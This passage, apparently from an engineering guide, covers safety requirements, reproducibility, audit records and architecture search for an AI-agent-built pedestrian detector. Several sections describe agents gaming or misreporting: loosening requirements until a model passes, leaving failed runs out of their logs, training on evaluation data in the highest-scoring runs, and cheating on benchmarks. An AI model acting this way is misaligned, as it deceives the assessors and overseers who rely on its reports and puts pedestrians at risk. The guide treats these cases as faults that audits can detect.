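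At 30 knots, with three seconds for the pilot to react, the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop. The system must detect signs from 85 metres, which leaves a little over a second, or 12 images, to confirm a sign. The component confirms a sign when the network detects it in enough of the 12 images, and Pai uses that rule to work out how often the network may miss a sign in a single image.

The same steps apply to the pedestrian detector, here with invented figures. The hazard is that the car hits someone on a crossing because none of its sensors detected them. Suppose the company accepts that the sensors together may miss one pedestrian in 100,000. If the radar misses one in 100, the detector may miss one in 1,000, provided that the two don't tend to miss the same people.

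At 30 mph the car needs about 22 metres to stop, including half a second to react. If detection starts 50 metres from the crossing, the car has about two seconds to detect a person, or ten images at five a second. Suppose it brakes when the detector finds a person in at least six of the ten. To miss fewer than one person in 1,000, the detector must find a person in about 91% of single images, which the team rounds up to 93%.

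This derivation shows a problem with AMLAS's sample wording, which specifies an *accuracy* of 0.93. If only 7% of images contain a person, a detector that never reports a person is 93% accurate. The requirement should be that the detector finds at least 93% of the people.

Each step also relies on something about the world that the detector cannot control:

| Level | Requirement | What it takes for granted |
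|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Sensors together miss at most 1 pedestrian in 100,000 | Someone entitled to accept that risk has accepted it |
| Component | Detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 | The radar misses at most 1 in 100, and not the same people |
| Model | Finds 93% of people in single images | The brakes work as expected, and a miss in one image doesn't make the next more likely |
| Data | Images cover the listed poses, light and weather | The list is complete |

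The assumption about successive images is the most doubtful. Suppose one person in 200 is someone the detector misses in every image, perhaps because they use a wheelchair. The detector then misses at least five people in 1,000, five times its allowance, yet it could still find 94% of people in single images. The team therefore needs a second requirement, tested on video, that limits how many people the detector misses over a whole approach to a crossing.

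### Data requirements and the coverage count

The team then asks which images developers would need to build and test such a model, using AMLAS's four properties:

- **Relevance:** images show crossings and street furniture from the countries where the company will sell the car. Hawkins and colleagues discuss JAAD, an open set of pedestrian videos with a wide range of poses but few types of crossing. A team that reuses it has to explain why those crossings are enough.
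- **Completeness:** every listed pose appears in every listed kind of light, with a minimum number of images for each pair.
- **Accuracy:** labellers record a pedestrian's position as the point of the body closest to the road. If one labeller marks the feet and another the middle of the body, a 5-pixel limit on position errors means little.
- **Balance:** the development data include at least, say, 300 images of wheelchair users, even if ordinary street footage would supply only 20.

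Each data requirement should name the model requirement it serves. Otherwise an agent that later deletes "redundant" images can't tell what it is removing.

Completeness is the easiest property to express as a count. In AMLAS's example, a system sorts road signs into 43 classes. The team divides the conditions into seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion (0 to 70% of the sign hidden). This gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. During validation, the team might find no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning.

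An empty cell means nobody has direct evidence of how the model performs in that combination of conditions. The model may still work there, since networks often perform well in conditions that lie between those in their training data. Someone has to decide whether the combination can occur on the road and, if it can, whether to collect or simulate images of it or keep the vehicle out of it.

Empty cells are normal. If a team scattered 16,856 images at random over the grid, about 6,200 cells would get none, and real footage is far more clustered than that. A cell that does contain images may still have too few to show that the model works there. To show with 95% confidence that the model is right 93% of the time in one cell, the team would need 42 images from that cell with no errors. Doing this for every cell would take about 708,000 images.

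The count also covers only the conditions that somebody listed. The grid has no cell for rain and fog together, because each image gets one kind of weather. Adding the condition of the sign (clean, dirty or covered in graffiti) would triple the grid to 50,568 cells, and a data set with exactly one image in every original cell would leave two-thirds of the larger grid empty. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can list every driving situation and asks for tests that cover the essential ones, but people still have to decide which situations are essential.

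### Why no check can show that the requirement is wrong

In 1997 the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson explained why testing cannot close the semantic gap between what people intend and what they write down. Zave later summarized their argument by saying that the environment is "the only thing" that matters in requirements.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three statements. The requirement, R, is a wish about the world, such as that the car doesn't hit people on crossings. The specification, S, describes what the machine must do at the point where it meets the world, such as finding 93% of the people in its images. The environment assertions, E, are facts that hold whatever the machine does, such as how fast the car can brake. Jackson writes the relationship as

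E, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows by logic from E and S together, with no further knowledge. In the table above, the last column belongs to E.

Tests check whether the detector meets its specification, S. If an assumption about the environment, E, is false, the detector can pass every test and the car can still hit people. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives the example of a door that opens for a valid password. The software meets its specification in both an office and a care home, but it works only in the office, where staff keep their passwords to themselves. Care home residents share theirs because they can't remember them.

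More testing doesn't reveal a mistake in the written requirement, because every test checks the component against that requirement. If the requirement defines a pedestrian as someone standing or walking, a detector that ignores wheelchair users can pass, and the test results won't show that anything is missing. Evidence of the mistake has to come from outside the requirement, such as from accident records or a person who notices the omission.

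Software can find contradictions between requirements. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) translates descriptions of an operational design domain (ODD) into formulas that a solver checks for consistency. This could catch a description that excludes all rain in one part and requires heavy rain in another. It would not catch one that omits dusk, because an omission doesn't create a contradiction.

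Ordinary words can also be ambiguous. Jackson asks whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. Similarly, it is unclear whether "pedestrian" includes someone on an electric scooter or a police officer directing traffic. If one agent labels the images and another writes the tests, both may adopt the same narrow reading, and the tests will not detect it. Jackson recommends building descriptions from terms that people can recognise reliably, so "any person who is not inside a vehicle" would be a better starting point.

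Jackson also warns that a new system changes its surroundings, and that traffic patterns and human habits are especially hard to predict. If pedestrians learn that these cars always stop, more of them may step out late. The two seconds in the derivation would then be too long, even though the detector had not changed.

### How well AI drafts hazard analyses and requirements

The largest test so far, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), collected 3,000 hazard analyses that certified engineers wrote for real car projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, how often the situation arises, and how easily people can avoid harm. A fixed table converts the ratings into a safety level from A to D, or "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough.

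Nine language models each analysed 1,000 test cases after seeing three worked examples. They named who was at risk almost perfectly, but the best model scored only 0.20 out of 1 for matching the engineers' account of how the accident would happen. The models often left out the slope of the road, poor visibility or the distance to the next car.

The models did worse than that description suggests at assigning the safety level, which determines how much work follows. The best model reached a macro-F1 of 0.261, a score out of 1 that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. A few hand-written rules scored 0.171, beating 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The engineers who reviewed the cases agreed with each other about 90% of the time before settling their differences.

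The most dangerous mistake is to classify a real hazard as QM, because the safety work on it then largely stops. The models did this in 14.9% of the cases that engineers had rated A to C. The rate rose to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues told the models to write out their reasoning first, so a written rationale is a poor reason to trust a drafted classification.

The model also rated some hazards too high. In one case, a car was slowing from 40 km/h with a pedestrian or cyclist crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers judged a collision easy to avoid and rated the hazard B, but the model rated it D. The higher rating would waste money without endangering anyone. The study covers one kind of malfunction, and an agent that can run a braking simulation might do better than a model that only answers a prompt. A company should test its own agent on hazard analyses that its engineers have already finished.

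*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) lists the faults of tools that use language models for hazard analysis. The tools cite safety standards that don't apply or don't exist, write constraints too vague to test, and keep no record linking a prompt to the text it produced. The researchers then had such a tool analyse its own design and counted how many of 21 rules for good analysis its output covered. A stronger pair of models covered 18 and a weaker pair covered 12. The count relies on matching words, so it shows that the models raised a topic, not that they handled it well.

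Their tool also helps prevent omissions by using ordinary software to generate every combination that the method requires. The model must then fill in each one or explain why it doesn't apply. The same approach would suit the coverage grid, though it can't add a dimension that the grid lacks.

A deterministic check can also give wrong results if its rules contain a drafting error. In *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (2026), a language model converts written safety guidelines into formal rules, and conventional software checks a vehicle's behaviour against them. The paper reports that this method finds and corrects inconsistencies effectively. But if the model omits an exception when it converts a guideline, the software will enforce the wrong rule in every check.

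### Who approves, and in what order

Agents can help by drafting requirements, searching accident reports for conditions nobody has listed, and measuring coverage, but a person with authority over the intended use has to approve the result. For the detector, that person must be able to change where the car may drive or stop its release.

The approver needs authority as well as knowledge, because some of the decisions have no correct answer. Tan points out that competent experts may legitimately disagree about whether an output meets a requirement. One such decision is whether to accept one missed pedestrian in 100,000, and the person who makes it should be answerable for it. Authority also gives the approver more options. An engineer who can only edit the detector's requirements may lower a threshold, while someone responsible for the whole car can add a second sensor or forbid driving at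 night.

A workable procedure has four steps:

1. **The agent drafts.** It writes each requirement with the hazard it comes from, the assumptions it relies on, and a test result that would violate it. The last item exposes vague wording such as "the system should be safe".
2. **A domain expert approves.** Before opening the draft, the expert writes down the ten or so situations that worry them most, then checks whether the draft covers them. Reading the draft first would make it harder to notice what is missing. The expert signs the assumptions as well as the numbers, and the person with authority over the use signs the accepted risk, if that is someone else.
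3. **A simulator or a second party challenges.** When the team simulates a system that obeys the requirements, the simulated detector should be the worst one that the wording allows, for example one that finds 93% of people but misses the same 7% in every image. An agent could be good at inventing such detectors. The simulator has its own assumptions, so if all its pedestrians walk, it will not reveal the wheelchair problem. Road-safety officers or disabled road users might.
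4. **The team versions every change.** Each entry records the old and new wording, the reason, the approver, and which test results the team already had.

When a new requirement arises during development, such as a limit on the detector's ODD, the applicant should also document any effect on the system's safety assessment, under DA-09 of EASA's *Concept Paper*.

The ODD also needs a companion document that sets out required behaviour. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) notes that an ODD describes where an automated vehicle may operate, but not what it must demonstrably do there. For example, "urban crossings at dusk" doesn't specify whether the car must slow for a person waiting at the kerb.

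### Requirements that loosen until the model passes

Both frameworks let a team change a requirement after a model fails, and EASA suggests that a team could stop refining the ODD once the model reaches its performance requirements. This flexibility is reasonable because early requirements are often wrong, but it also makes it easy for an agent whose goal is a passing model to change the requirements or the ODD until the model passes.

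Earlier, the detector failed because it got 28 of 200 dusk images wrong, an accuracy of 0.86. Several edits would make that failure disappear without improving the detector:

| Edit | Effect | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Apply 0.93 to all lighting combined | The score becomes 0.94 | Whether the requirement still covers each condition separately |
| Exclude people who are more than half hidden | If this removes 30 dusk images, 17 of them misses, the dusk score becomes 0.935 | Whether the car will still meet such people |
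| Limit the ODD to daylight | The dusk images drop out | Whether anything stops the car from driving at dusk |

An agent can write a respectable justification for any of these edits, so a better test is what prompted the edit. A sound edit starts with a new fact about the road or the vehicle, such as measurements showing that the radar misses one person in 500 instead of one in 100. Anyone can then repeat the derivation from the hazard and get the new number. If the only new fact is the model's score, the team has fitted the requirement to the model.

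Assessors can look for this in the version history by comparing the date of each change with the dates of the test runs. They can also score the final model against every earlier version of the requirements. If the model fails version 3 and passes version 4, the team has to defend the edit between them. Honest corrections should sometimes make a requirement stricter, so if all nine changes in a project made the requirements easier to pass, an assessor should go back to the first version and ask the approver to justify each change.

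## Recording and reproducing training runs driven by AI agents

An assessor who suspects that a team loosened a requirement after a failed test needs a dated record of every test run. Agents could make such records more complete, because software can log every command an agent issues. But agents launch far more runs than people do, and the AI model behind an agent may no longer be available when an assessor asks about it. A team therefore has to decide early what it wants others to be able to reproduce.

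### Three meanings of "reproducible"

A recipe is everything needed to train one model without further decisions: the list of images, the code and the settings. Engineers use "reproducible" for three different things:

- **Replay:** someone runs the recipe again with nothing changed and gets identical weights.
- **Retraining:** someone runs the recipe with different random numbers and gets a different detector that is equally good.
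- **Rerunning the agent:** someone gives the agent the same task again and gets an equally good recipe, perhaps with a different network.

Replay can show that the released weights came from the declared images and code, with nothing added. Retraining can show that a good score wasn't luck. Rerunning the agent measures how dependable it is, which matters if the company wants to use the agent to build the next version.

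AMLAS doesn't require developers to record random seeds or library versions. A developer could fill in both of the logs that Hawkins and colleagues ask for, one on data and one on model development, without including either.

EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02 of the Concept Paper, mainly calls for retraining the model. Its suggested methods for LM-07, the objective on reproducible training, measure how much the results vary when engineers train on different samples of the data. Under LM-11, EASA also names hyperparameter tuning as a possible source of instability. That comes close to the question of how much an agent's reruns would vary, but no objective covers rerunning a whole search.

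CM-01, the configuration management objective, also lists reproducibility but doesn't define it. For ordinary software, reproducibility usually means rebuilding the same program from archived files. The equivalent for a neural network is replay. An applicant should ask EASA whether it expects identical weights.

### Why two training runs differ

A network starts training with random weights and receives its images in random order. Both depend on the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, but fixing the seed often isn't enough to reproduce them. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that different processors turn the same seed into different random numbers, and that ordinary data-loading software changes the order of the data when the number of GPUs changes.

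Rounding also makes training runs vary. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the answer. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding 4 again gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. A GPU splits a long sum into thousands of parts and may combine them in a different order on each run. The differences are tiny, but training can amplify them. According to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), Summers and Dinneen found that changing one bit in the initial weights led to vastly different final models.

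Software versions also affect reproducibility. For example, upgrading cuDNN, NVIDIA's neural network library, may silently change the routine a GPU uses for the same layer (*Mojo*, 2026). When a company modifies an approved model, EASA treats moving to a newer version of the training framework as a change of development environment.

Engineers can remove most of this variation when the machine type and software are fixed. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. It also cites PyTorch's guidance that identical results are not generally guaranteed across GPU types or software releases.

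Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, went further and trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can replay any step, bit for bit, on different hardware. They fixed the order of every sum and of the data. Training ran about five times slower than with optimised PyTorch. If the pedestrian detector trains in six hours, a fivefold slowdown would add a day to the final training run, which is acceptable. Training all 400 candidates this way would add 400 machine-days. Their library is also proprietary, so for most teams it makes more sense to replay on the same type of machine.

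### How much retraining changes a detector

Wang (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, trained one small detector with five seeds. Its mAP50 (a score from 0 to 1) averaged 0.825 with a standard deviation of 0.007. The run that Wang had originally reported, at 0.836, was the best of the five. Wang had also compared five setups, including a network with 12 times as many parameters, and their scores spanned only 0.015, about the range expected from changing the seed alone.

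Testing only three seeds can badly understate how much results vary between training runs. On medium-sized objects, Wang's first three seeds had a standard deviation of 0.003, and adding two more raised it to 0.025. Scores for individual classes also varied more than the overall score, so the detector's results for wheelchair users or for dusk will probably vary more than its overall accuracy.

Scores vary between seeds by a similar amount on street scenes. In *Foundation Model Priors Enhance Object Focus in Feature Space* (2025), runs with three different seeds scored 41.0, 41.3 and 41.6 out of 100 on finding people in fog. A detector in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) had a standard deviation of 0.8 points over five seeds. *Order Matters* (2026) reports less variation, 0.06 to 0.15 points on COCO, a large general benchmark, though from only three seeds each.

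A calculation in *LUMA* (2026), a benchmark of models that outline objects in images, implies that two runs of the same recipe should differ by more than about 2.8 standard deviations only 5% of the time. If the pedestrian detector's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.004, two runs could easily differ by 0.01. The agent's 34-layer network beat the 18-layer one by only 0.003, so retraining both could reverse the order.

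### How much rerunning the agent changes the recipe

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random. Engineers can turn this sampling off by setting the "temperature" to zero, but the output may still vary. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that the size of a batch can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers. One different word early on can lead an agent to take different actions. The same paper notes that DeepSeek-V4's training software gives identical results whatever the batch, so developers who control their own machines can solve this problem, though companies that rent a model can't.

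The most useful measurements for development agents come from Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). They gave agents a working program that predicts late flights and asked them to improve its training code. They tested six combinations of agent software and language model, running each 52 times under fixed settings. They scored the results by AUC, the chance that the trained program ranks a late flight above an on-time one.

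| What varied | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average gain over the starting program (0.715) | about 0.028 |
| Typical standard deviation between identical agent runs | 0.0107 |
| Gap between the best and worst of the six combinations, on average | 0.0095 |
| Difference when the researchers reran a finished program from scratch | about 0.0002 |

The agents nearly always helped, but the program a team got depended heavily on chance. Rerunning the agent changed the score about 50 times as much as rerunning its finished program. The ratio would probably be much smaller for a neural network such as a pedestrian detector, because these programs trained decision trees, which vary less from run to run.

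Other studies disagree about how consistent agents are. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus analyzed 60,000 attempts at coding tasks and found that an agent's pass rate could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they counted, even at temperature zero. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an office task in one run and 0.10 in another. But GPT-6 Astra was very consistent in *cua-speedrun* (2026), where it attempted 50 computer tasks five times each. It earned full credit every time on 42 tasks and never on six, so whether it earned full credit varied on only two. Those tasks have a definite end point, though, unlike developing a detector.

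The provider may also change its hosted language model without notice. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of each agent program and the name of each language model, but they couldn't control or record which build the provider was running. Providers also withdraw old versions. An assessor who examines the detector three years later may be unable to rerun the agent at all, so a safety case shouldn't depend on rerunning it.

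### What to put under configuration control

Since the agent may become unavailable, the team should keep all of its inputs and outputs. Hashes make most of these records easier to check. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and changing one pixel of an image changes its hash.

| Item | What to store |
|---|---|
| Data | A hash of every image and label file, the list of files in each data set, and every deletion or relabelling |
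| Code | The exact version of the data preparation, training and scoring code |
| Environment | Versions of libraries and drivers, and the type and number of GPUs |
| Agent | Provider, model version, dates of use, agent software and all settings |
| Prompts | The agent's standing instructions and every later message from a person |
| Tool outputs | Every command the agent issued, the reply it received and the files it changed |
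| Runs | Every run launched, with its seed, settings, times, scores and reason for stopping |

EASA's suggested list under CM-01 covers only the data and the tools that transformed them. But the objective applies to all the constituent's "life-cycle data", so it seems fair to read it as including the rest of the table.

The recorded settings should include those left at their defaults. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka didn't set how much reasoning the models should do, and for some models the provider's default turned out to be the maximum. A later user with a different default would be running a different agent.

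Storing tool outputs takes the most space, but it lets an auditor retrace development without the agent. The auditor can rerun a recorded command, such as the one that removed blurred images, and compare its output with the stored output.

### Freezing the recipe

The team can then take the agent out of the final training altogether:

1. **The agent hands over a script.** The script contains the settings and the list of image hashes. It doesn't call an AI model or need an internet connection.
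2. **The team turns the agent's judgements into data.** If the agent relabelled 300 images, the new labels become versioned files, so nobody has to ask the agent to make the same decisions again.
3. **An engineer runs the script on a clean machine.** The machine holds only the stored items, and the agent has no access to it.
4. **The team chooses the seeds and the release rule in advance.** For example, it might train with seeds 1 to 10 and release the detector whose accuracy is closest to the average.
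5. **The team freezes the released weights.** Verification results apply to those weights and not to the other nine detectors.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored their agents in a similar way, by rerunning each delivered program where the agent couldn't reach it. In one group of 156 runs, four programs failed when rerun. A team relying on the agents' own reported scores would have missed those failures.

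Freezing a choice preserves it whether it was good or bad. It does not establish whether the agent's logged reasons are believable or whether the agent needed tool qualification.

### Testing whether retraining gives an equivalent detector

In an invented example, a team trains the frozen recipe with ten seeds and scores each detector on the 2,000 internal test images, which keeps the verification images unused. The accuracies range from 0.949 to 0.961, with a mean of 0.954 and a standard deviation of 0.004. The agent's original 0.961 was therefore a lucky run, as one should expect of the best result from a large search. The team should report 0.954 in the safety case as the recipe's accuracy.

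All ten detectors exceed 0.93, but from ten passes the company can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that at least 74% of retrained detectors would pass. Showing that at least 95% would pass, at the same confidence, takes 59 runs without a failure. The difference matters if the company expects to retrain regularly, and much less if it releases one detector and verifies that one.

Suppose an assessor's laboratory retrains the recipe with ten seeds on its own machines and gets an average of 0.953. The two sides should have agreed beforehand on the largest difference they would tolerate, say 0.005, or ten images. With this spread, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.002 to 0.004, which is entirely within ±0.005, so the results count as equivalent. Finding no statistically significant difference would be too weak a test, because with two runs on each side almost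 any pair of recipes would pass.

Ten seeds per side are barely enough, because two identical recipes would pass this test only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for 15 seeds.

Conditions with few images need a different rule. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use a standard approximation for the number of runs per group needed to detect a gap, 16 × (standard deviation)² ÷ (gap)². Detecting a gap of 0.005 in overall accuracy takes about 10 runs per group. If accuracy at dusk has a standard deviation of 0.02, detecting the same gap there takes 256. If 200 of the internal test images show dusk, a more practical rule is to hold each retrained detector to the existing limit of 14 errors.

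### Signed records and provenance standards

A digital signature shows who signed a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record was true or complete when signed. Who creates the record is therefore important in agent-driven development, because an agent that writes and signs its own log can leave things out.

SLSA, a software standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, grades provenance, meaning the record of where and how a piece of software was built. At its first build level, a record exists. At the second, the service that runs the build creates and signs the record, and at the third, the build steps can't reach the signing key. A team could treat the final training as a build and aim for the third level, which would keep the key away from any code the agent wrote. The foundation also has a model-signing project, which hashes all of a model's files and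 signs the list, so a carmaker can check that the weights in the vehicle are the ones the team released. Neither covers the search that came before the final training, so the team has to protect the agent's log separately. It could include in each entry the hash of the previous one and send the latest hash to the assessor every day. Deleting or rewriting an old entry would then change all the later hashes.

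Donaghy and colleagues show that a record can be much stronger when others can replay it. They publish a hash of the model's state for each of about 81,000 training steps, and an auditor can replay any one step on an ordinary computer and compare hashes. An auditor who checks 1% of the steps has only a 1% chance of catching a single falsified step, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many auditors share the work. In *Verde* (2025), Arun and colleagues instead have several parties run the same training, and a referee recomputes only the point where their results diverge. If a detector takes only six hours to train, the assessor can replay the whole run.

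### How records go wrong

Auditors can find most faults by comparing the team's record with something the agent didn't write:

| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| Failed runs are missing | Compare the log with the computing bill |
| The agent trained on test images | Compare the hashes of the files each run read with the test list |
| The recipe relies on a file only the agent had | Run it on a clean machine |
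| The team reports its best seed | Retrain with seeds the auditor picks |
| The provider changed the model during the project | Have the agent repeat a fixed labelling task each week and compare error rates |
| Someone rewrote the log | Compare it with the hashes the assessor received |

Failed runs missing from the log are probably the most common fault, because an agent that summarises its work has little reason to mention crashes. Suppose each run takes two GPU-hours and the log lists 400 runs, or 800 hours, but the bill shows 930. The other 130 hours could be 65 unlogged runs. Some may be harmless debugging, but if all 65 were failed trainings, then 14% of runs failed, and EASA would want that evidence of instability under LM-11. The team can prevent the gap by letting the agent start runs only through a scheduler that numbers and logs each one. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka do report their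 failures. Of the 116 runs they started in their first study, 113 delivered a program and 103 received a score.

Auditors should look hardest at the best results. In the main study, 10 of the 312 runs broke the data rules, for instance by training on labelled examples meant only for evaluation. These included the seven highest-scoring runs, and removing all ten cut the best score from 0.829 to 0.770. A team that picks the top candidate without auditing the search is therefore quite likely to pick one that broke the rules. Rerunning the agent a few times probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because at a rate of 10 in 312, three reruns would all follow the rules about 90% of the time.

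## Justifying an architecture and hyperparameters chosen by automated search

An audit can remove the candidates that broke the data rules, but it doesn't show why the model chosen from the rest has 34 layers instead of 18. Under AMLAS, the safety case should justify that choice through claims G4.5 to G4.7, and Hawkins and colleagues accept an engineer's experience as a basis for choosing the type of model. When a program or an agent made the choice, the team may have only a table of scores to justify it, and the best score in a large table is usually higher than the model's true performance.

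### How architecture search and AutoML work

AutoML extends architecture search to the type of model, the preparation of the data and the hyperparameters. Both have three parts:

- **Search space:** the designs the program may try. For the pedestrian detector, a person might allow four depths, five widths, three image sizes, six learning rates and four levels of image distortion, which makes 1,440 combinations.
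- **Search strategy:** how the program picks the next design. Random search draws designs blindly. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and tries whatever looks most promising. Evolutionary search makes small changes to the best designs.
- **Performance estimation:** how the program scores a design. Full training is the most reliable method but also the most expensive, so many programs use a cheaper stand-in, such as the score after a short training run.

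Short training runs can be poor predictors of final performance. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) compares scores after one epoch (one pass through the training data) with results after 20. The correlation was 0.756 on SVHN, a set of house-number photos, but −0.024 for one type of network on CIFAR-10, another set of small images, so the early score was of no use there. In that setting, brute-force search had the best average early score of five methods and the worst average final result. A team that relies on short runs should fully train a sample of candidates, including some that scored badly, and check that the ranking holds.

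A search over a fixed space is fairly easy to defend. If a program draws 400 designs at random from the space, there is at least a 98% chance that at least one is among the best 1%. An assessor can check that claim without knowing anything about neural networks. However, the program may still fail to identify the good design, because the scores are noisy.

### How an agent's search differs

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *TraceML* that AutoML searches a fixed set of configurations, while agents rewrite the pipeline itself. Because an agent's options aren't listed in advance, nobody can calculate what share of them it tried.

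The agent's choices also depend on its earlier results. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had one language model design an image classifier over about ten weeks. The agent ran roughly 100 experiments, changing one thing at a time and keeping a change only if the score beat the current best. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 27 percentage points, and the first change the agent kept produced about 80% of that gain.

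In the last phase, the agent found a small improvement and then proposed five variations on it in a row, all of which failed. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the keep-or-undo rule, which rewards small, safe steps. The agent's instructions also suggested checks with several random seeds, but it never ran them. This was one agent on one problem, but an assessor should expect a final design to depend partly on whichever change happened to work early.

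Some choices never appear in the log. In *Atlas* (2026), a researcher who used such agents reported discovering by accident that the agent had set the sample size to 20 instead of 2,000. Another found that one wrong "if" statement had invalidated an entire experiment, and noticed only because the result looked suspicious to an expert.

### What agents achieve on machine-learning engineering

The usual test is MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent builds a model for each one, and a grader compares the model's score on hidden data with the human leaderboard. In November 2026, *Pro² Agent* (2026) reported medal-winning scores on 76.0% of the competitions, with 48 hours allowed for each. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reported 70.2% in August.

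Small differences between such figures mean little. The 76.0% comes from a single run, and ScienceFlow's rate rises to 72.0% if a competition counts as won when any archived run earned a medal. *MLE-World* (2026) used 17 of the tasks and found that 12 yielded no gold medals, while one yielded more than half of the total. One of its search methods beat another by 9.8 points on gold medals but trailed it by 4.4 points on average position among the human entrants.

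Cheating also affects the results. In *Praxist* (2026), the researchers discarded the whole line of work behind the best attempt on 9 of the 75 tasks after a review. On 4 of those tasks, the clean replacement earned a lower medal.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, compared four elaborate agent systems with one long session of a simple coding agent. Given the same language model, hardware and time, the simple agent matched or beat all four systems with every leading model they tested. An assessor should therefore probably care more about which language model ran the search than about the software around it.

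These results show that agents can build accurate models, often better than most human entrants'. They are much weaker evidence of safety, because a competition rewards a high average score on hidden data.

### Why the best of 400 scores is too high

Suppose all 400 candidate detectors have a true accuracy of 0.92, so none meets the requirement of 0.93. Each one's score on the 2,000 internal test images will differ a little from 0.92 by chance. The typical size of that difference, the standard error, is

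√(0.92 × 0.08 / 2,000) ≈ 0.006

The largest of 400 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.97 standard errors above the mean on average, so the best score will be near

0.92 + 2.97 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.938

About 20 of the 400 would score at least 0.93 by luck, though none of them should pass, so the winner appears to pass comfortably. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

The effect is much worse for small groups of images. If every candidate has a true accuracy of 0.88 on the 200 dusk images, the best dusk score will be about 0.94. An agent searching for a detector that also works at dusk is therefore quite likely to choose one that scored well there by chance.

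The calculation assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, but they aren't, because detectors trained on the same images tend to fail on the same pictures. This shrinks the effect. If the correlation between any two candidates' errors is 0.75, the expected best score falls to 0.929. The search still isn't safe, because the 2,000 images may happen to be easy, which would raise every score together. The best candidate would still reach 0.93 roughly four times in ten.

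Real candidates also differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average as well as lucky. If true accuracies vary around 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and errors are independent, the best score will be about 0.955 and that detector's true accuracy about 0.945. If every candidate had a true accuracy of 0.92, luck alone would not explain the agent's winning score of 0.961. But the winning recipe averaged only 0.954 when the team retrained it.

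Experiments with agents have found both large and small amounts of overfitting to validation data. In an appendix to *cua-speedrun*, an agent searched for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from 32 of them. Over 34 attempts, it cut the error on its validation data from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a model it had never seen rose from 3.90 to 4.00. In *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals* (2026), agents spent 400 rounds looking for better formulas for a quantum chemistry calculation. GPT 5.4 tied for the best validation score, but its results on the held-out test were no better than at the start.

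By contrast, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, ran Claude agents on eight machine-learning datasets for up to several hundred rounds each. Scores on the validation data stayed close to scores on untouched data throughout. Those validation sets had 5,000 to 50,000 examples, and the other two searches probably had far fewer. With 2,000 test images and 200 at dusk, the detector's team can't assume that its scores will agree as closely.

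A noisy score can also lead an agent to submit the wrong model. Brilliantov and colleagues measured how far an agent's chosen submission fell short of the best one it had made. The gap was 1.9 percentile points for a single long session and 6.8 for the best of several independent attempts. They suggest that the single session did better because it reused the same scoring code, a precaution any team could easily copy.

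### Fresh images and corrected bounds

The simplest remedy is to score the winner once on images that played no part in the search. The team can use the 1,500 verification images if they represent real use, or collect a separate set. The winner's luck in the search doesn't carry over to new images, so a detector with a true accuracy of 0.92 will score about 0.92 on them.

As with EASA's generalisation bounds, the score must exceed 0.93 by a margin. At 95% confidence, the detector must get at least 1,412 of the 1,500 images right, a score of 0.941. A detector whose true accuracy is 0.92 would reach that score less than once in 500 tests. The guarantee weakens if the team tests a second candidate on the same images.

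If no fresh images exist, the team can apply the standard correction for the number of candidates, which divides the allowed 5% chance of error by 400. In the example where every detector has a true accuracy of 0.92 and the best scores 0.938, the ordinary 95% lower limit is 0.928, which is above the true accuracy. The corrected limit is 0.916. The agent's real winner scored 0.961, which gives a corrected limit of about 0.943, so the detector would pass.

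That correction only works if someone fixed all 400 designs before seeing any scores. An agent designs candidate 200 after seeing how the first 199 did, so it can gradually adapt to the test images. Bertran and colleagues handle this with a program that gives the agent only one bit of feedback after each attempt, which is whether the new model beat the best so far. This limits the number of possible feedback sequences, so the team can correct for all of them at once. On all eight datasets, agents with this one-bit feedback did at least as well as agents that saw the full score.

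This method requires a wider margin between the measured score and the accuracy it supports. With 400 attempts, at most seven improvements and 2,000 images, a score of 0.961 supports an accuracy of only 0.914, even with the sharper version of the formula. Supporting 0.93 would take about 4,000 images. For most teams, 1,500 fresh images are a better choice.

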